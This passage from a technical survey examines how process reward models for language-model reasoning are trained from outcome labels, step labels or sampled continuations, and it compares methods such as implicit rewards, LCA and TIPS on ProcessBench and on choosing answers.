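where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. To see why, note that $e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}$ is just the probability ratio of the complete answer. Averaging over the reference model's completions cancels its probabilities for them. The trained model's probabilities for all completions add up to 1, so only the ratio for the prefix remains.

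This average approaches the ordinary mean when $\beta$ is very large and the reward of the best possible completion when $\beta$ is very small. If right answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, then with $\beta = 0.05$, a prefix from which half the completions succeed scores 0.97, and one from which only 5% succeed still scores 0.85. With $\beta$ this small, the score mostly indicates whether a right answer is still possible.

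The formula holds for any two language models, even if neither has learned anything about right answers, because it describes the average of the model's own reward $r_\theta$. Once that reward is fixed for every possible answer, its division among the tokens is also fixed, because probabilities must add up to 1. But the training labels cover only a few answers and constrain only the total reward for each. The step scores are therefore reliable only if the model's reward is also accurate for completions outside its training data.

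The same approach works for agents that use tools. *AgentRM* (2025) computes a probability ratio for each action and trains the total of these ratios to match a progress score from the environment.

| Score | What it estimates | After an error that the model never corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix score from outcome labels | Chance of a right final answer | Falls and stays low |
| Change in that score | Effect of the latest step on that chance | Falls at the error, then returns to about 0 |
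| Log-ratios summed up to the step | Soft average of the model's own reward over completions | Falls and stays low |
| Log-ratios of one step | Change in that soft average | Falls at the error, then returns to about 0 |

The last column describes ideal scores. A trained model may miss the error altogether.

### Ground truths for reasoning steps

Human annotators can check the steps directly. Uesato and colleagues asked theirs to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that contains wrong information or must be undone for the solution to succeed. All earlier steps count as correct and all later ones as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems.

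*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels only the position of the first error in a solution, or that there is none. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the steps after an error are correct. If a solution calculates $x = 2$ when $x$ is 3, for example, the algebra that follows may be valid even though it uses the wrong number. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models, mostly to competition problems. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked the solutions, and three had to agree on each label. Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30% of the initial solutions, mainly because no three of up to five annotators agreed, so the benchmark leaves out many of the most debatable cases.

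The third kind of ground truth doesn't need annotators. A language model finishes the solution several times from each prefix, and a program counts how many of the final answers are right. A *soft* label is the share of successes, while a *hard* label is 1 if any attempt succeeds. Labelling one ten-step solution with eight attempts per step takes 80 completions. The labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success from a prefix is 5%, all eight attempts fail about two-thirds of the time.

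Even without noise, a step's success rate can differ from its correctness. The first step of an Olympiad solution may be correct even if the model almost never solves the problem from there. Conversely, a faulty step can lead to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The solution includes the nonsensical statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but reaches the correct answer of 12 masks in two days.

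Solutions that contain errors but still reach the right final answer are common on hard problems. Among solutions with a right final answer, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% for GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. In the Omni-MATH part of the benchmark, 259 of the 759 faulty solutions reach the right answer, so a model that accepted every solution with a right answer would miss at least a third of the faulty ones.

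Correlation and R² are poor metrics for these labels. In a ten-step solution whose first error is at step 6, the labels are five ones followed by five zeros. A score that falls by the same amount at every step, whatever the solution contains, has a correlation of 0.87 with these labels but cannot locate an error. In a fully correct solution, the correlation is undefined because every label is the same.

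Adding up step rewards is also a poor way to judge a proof or calculation that a single error can invalidate. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the example of 100 steps that are each correct with probability 99%. On average, 99 steps are correct, but the whole chain is correct only 37% of the time.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can locate the first error in a solution. It measures accuracy separately on faulty solutions, where the model must identify exactly the first faulty step, and on correct solutions, where it must find no error. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. Accuracies of 40% and 90% give an F1 of 55, while a model that never reports an error scores 0.

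One can locate the first error from step scores by choosing the first step whose probability of being correct is below a threshold such as 0.5. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) instead calculates, for each step, the probability that the first error occurs there. If the first three steps have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, the probability that the first error is at the third step is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.50$.

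### Outcome-trained models tested on step labels

Uesato and colleagues found early evidence that a model can learn about steps from outcome labels. They compared the predictions of their outcome-trained model with human labels on 913 steps from 162 solutions. The predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but agreed only 77% of the time with the outcome labels used in training. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer.

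They also used the model to choose among 96 solutions per problem. Of the chosen solutions with a right answer, 4.4% contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% under majority voting and 3.5% with a model trained on step labels. The raters disagreed too often to tell whether the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% was real.

The 85% figure doesn't show that the model located errors precisely. If the first error in a ten-step solution is at step 5 and the model marks steps as wrong only from step 7, it still agrees with the labels on eight of the ten steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be specific to this kind of problem, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. Faulty reasoning often does lead to a right answer on the harder parts of ProcessBench.

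Yuan and colleagues tested implicit process rewards by selecting the best of up to 64 solutions to each problem. They scored each solution by its lowest step reward. The method did better than their version of Math-Shepherd, which trains on labels from sampled continuations and needed 38.8 times as much computation to collect its data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve results further. This test measures how well a model ranks whole solutions, so the results don't show whether the rewards locate errors.

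Implicit rewards have done much worse on ProcessBench. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports an average F1 of 23.8 for scoring whole prefixes and 25.4 for scoring only the tokens in the current step. Ordinary outcome models can have similar problems. In two case studies in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), one such model's step scores fluctuated and poorly matched whether the steps were correct.

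#### Letting the weakest step determine the outcome

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, attribute such failures to how these methods connect steps to outcomes. Implicit rewards add up the contributions of all steps, so a wrong answer counts against the good steps as much as the faulty one. Labels from sampled continuations depend on what the model happens to write next. Their method, LCA, assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong.

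The most direct version would estimate the probability $p_t$ that each prefix contains an error and take the highest as the prediction for the whole solution. This failed in a revealing way. The last prefix is the complete solution, so the model learned to judge only that one and gave all earlier prefixes a meaningless constant score. LCA instead uses a weighted average:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

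Suppose the error probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Their plain average is 0.5. The weighted average is 0.65 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.89, close to the maximum, with $\alpha = 0.2$. Every prefix keeps some weight, so the early ones still affect the result.

Jia, Fang and colleagues trained several methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The last column shows how often each method chose a correct answer from up to 64 candidates, averaged over three models that wrote the solutions and three numbers of candidates.

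| Method | Labels for training | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit process rewards | Final outcomes | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| Math-Shepherd | Sampled continuations | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| SCAN | Sampled continuations, with noise reduced | 29.1 | 54.2% |
| OmegaPRM | Continuations from a tree search | 30.8 | 46.1% |
| PQM | Rankings that rely on an estimated error location | 38.1 | 52.0% |
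| LCA | Final outcomes | 40.2 | 55.2% |

LCA did best at both choosing answers and finding errors, but across the six methods the two scores were only weakly correlated (0.23). SCAN, for example, was second at choosing answers and second to last at finding errors. This is the same gap between ranking trajectories and rewarding steps, here in language models, although six methods are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

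LCA's result depends partly on step labels, because Jia, Fang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by its F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. They acknowledge that LCA still trails models trained on human step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) report a score of 56.5 for a model with the same base trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels.

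Part of this gap may come from the outcome labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues also tried labelling each PRM800K solution by whether people had found a faulty step in it, rather than by its final answer. With these labels and $\alpha = 0.2$, their method came close to a model trained on every step label. One label per solution can therefore be enough if it correctly indicates whether the reasoning contains an error, which a correct final answer often doesn't. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) nevertheless concludes that step labels remain particularly important for ProcessBench. In its comparison, a model with additional large-scale step supervision scored highest overall, while one trained on estimated, unchecked pseudo-labels scored very low.

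#### Writing out the check

Fan and colleagues got much higher scores by having the reward model reason in words. Their method, TIPS, trains a language model to judge solutions.

1. The model reads a problem and a solution, and writes out its reasoning about the solution.
2. It labels every step as valid or invalid, then gives a verdict on the final answer.
3. A program assigns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The step labels have no effect on the reward.
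4. Training compares several such responses to the same solution and makes every token more probable in those with above-average reward.

If checking the steps helps the model reach the right verdict, this training should favour responses that check them well. Training on only 3,200 labelled solutions substantially raised the average ProcessBench F1 of both versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model.

| Model | ProcessBench F1 |
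|---|---|
| Implicit process rewards, 197,000 solutions | 41.5 |
| AutoPSV, an earlier outcome-based method, 197,000 solutions | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before and after TIPS | 63.8 and 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before and after TIPS | 60.3 and 85.2 |
| o1-mini, without extra training | 87.9 |

The two earlier methods in the table also use Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but they output scores without written reasoning. That model already reached 63.8 when Fan and colleagues simply asked it to check solutions. TIPS therefore seems to strengthen a skill the model already had, so these results don't show that outcome labels could teach that skill from scratch. When the model had to output labels without reasoning first, its F1 started at 47.5 and rose by only 0.7 during the first pass through the data, compared with a rise of 13.9 when it wrote out its reasoning.

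TIPS also finds some errors that don't affect the answer. On Omni-MATH, a model that accepted every solution with a correct final answer could score at most 79.4. The Thinking version scored 80.0, so it must have located errors in at least a few solutions with correct answers.

Fan and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on the information that the written reasoning $Z$ contains about the true step labels $Y$:

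$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

Here $D$ is the true outcome, $R$ is what the model represents internally before it starts to reason, and $P_e$ is its error rate on the verdict. The first term on the right is the initial uncertainty about the outcome. The second grows with the error rate up to one half, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain if all the step labels were known. Suppose the outcome is initially a coin toss (1 bit), the verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels fully determine the outcome. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. But finding which of eight equally likely steps has the first error takes 3 bits, so the bound could hold even if the reasoning only revealed that there was an error somewhere.

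A model can get better at judging whether solutions are correct without getting better at locating errors. When Fan and colleagues applied TIPS to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its accuracy on outcomes rose quickly, but its F1 on ProcessBench, which tests error location, peaked early and then fell. They suspect that the model learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions. A version first trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, improved on both measures.

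Better error location also had little effect on choosing answers. With eight candidates per problem, the Thinking version chose a right answer 72.8% of the time before TIPS and 73.3% afterwards, although its F1 rose by 25 points. At least one candidate was right for 78.1% of the problems, so there was room to improve.

The gains were smaller for agents that use tools. On AgentProcessBench, which measures how often a model finds the first error, TIPS raised the average from 43.7% to 49.1% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 42.5% to 45.0% for the Instruct version. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, in which case no single recorded step is clearly wrong.

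Comparisons across papers need caution because the same published model can have very different scores. EurusPRM-Stage2, which uses implicit rewards, has an average F1 of 31.3 in Jia, Fang and colleagues' table and 46.6 in Fan and colleagues' table. This 15.3-point gap is larger than most of the differences between methods in the LCA experiment, and it may come from how each evaluation converted the rewards into an error location.

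### Two definitions of credit for a revision

The definition of credit can change which actions look good, even when every intermediate result has a measured score. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (Tian, Tang and Wu, 2026) studies a task in which a model sees an image and writes a program in TikZ, a drawing language, to reproduce it. The model revises the program after seeing the drawing or error message it produces. A similarity measure scores the drawing before the revision ($S_0$) and after it ($S_1$), and a program that fails to run scores 0.

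The credit for the revision could be the final score $S_1$ or the improvement $S_1 - S_0$. Training compares attempts at the same image, so it subtracts the group's average credit. With just two attempts, the two definitions can give opposite results.

| Attempt | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | Credit from final score | Credit from improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.65 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.125 | +0.125 |

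Attempt A gets positive credit from the final score because its first drawing was good, even though the revision made it worse.

Tian, Tang and Wu calculated both kinds of credit for the revisions in 8,000 attempts from a completed training run, with a group of eight attempts for each of 1,000 images. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.38. The sign of the credit differed for 37.2% of the attempts, and the revision with the highest credit differed in 74.5% of the groups. For the first program, they compared credit from the final score with credit from $S_0$. These agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.74 and different signs for 21.4% of the attempts.

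These figures compare two definitions, neither of which is a ground truth. They involve no learned reward model, so the correlation of 0.38 is not comparable with the correlations between predicted and true rewards in robot control. Although the two definitions disagree over revisions, they give the same policy-gradient update on average, apart from details such as clipping. This is because the score $S_0$ is already fixed when the model starts its revision, so subtracting it does not change the average update. Using the final score without subtracting $S_0$ does add noise, because the first drawings vary in quality.

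That noise may still have affected training. In both runs that used the final score as credit for the revision, the outputs grew until they hit the length limit, and by about the 26th iteration every program failed to run. The run that credited revisions with their improvement and first programs with the final score completed all 125 iterations. Another run credited revisions the same way but credited first programs with $S_0$, and it broke down after about 80 iterations. Each combination was run only once, so chance could explain some of these differences.
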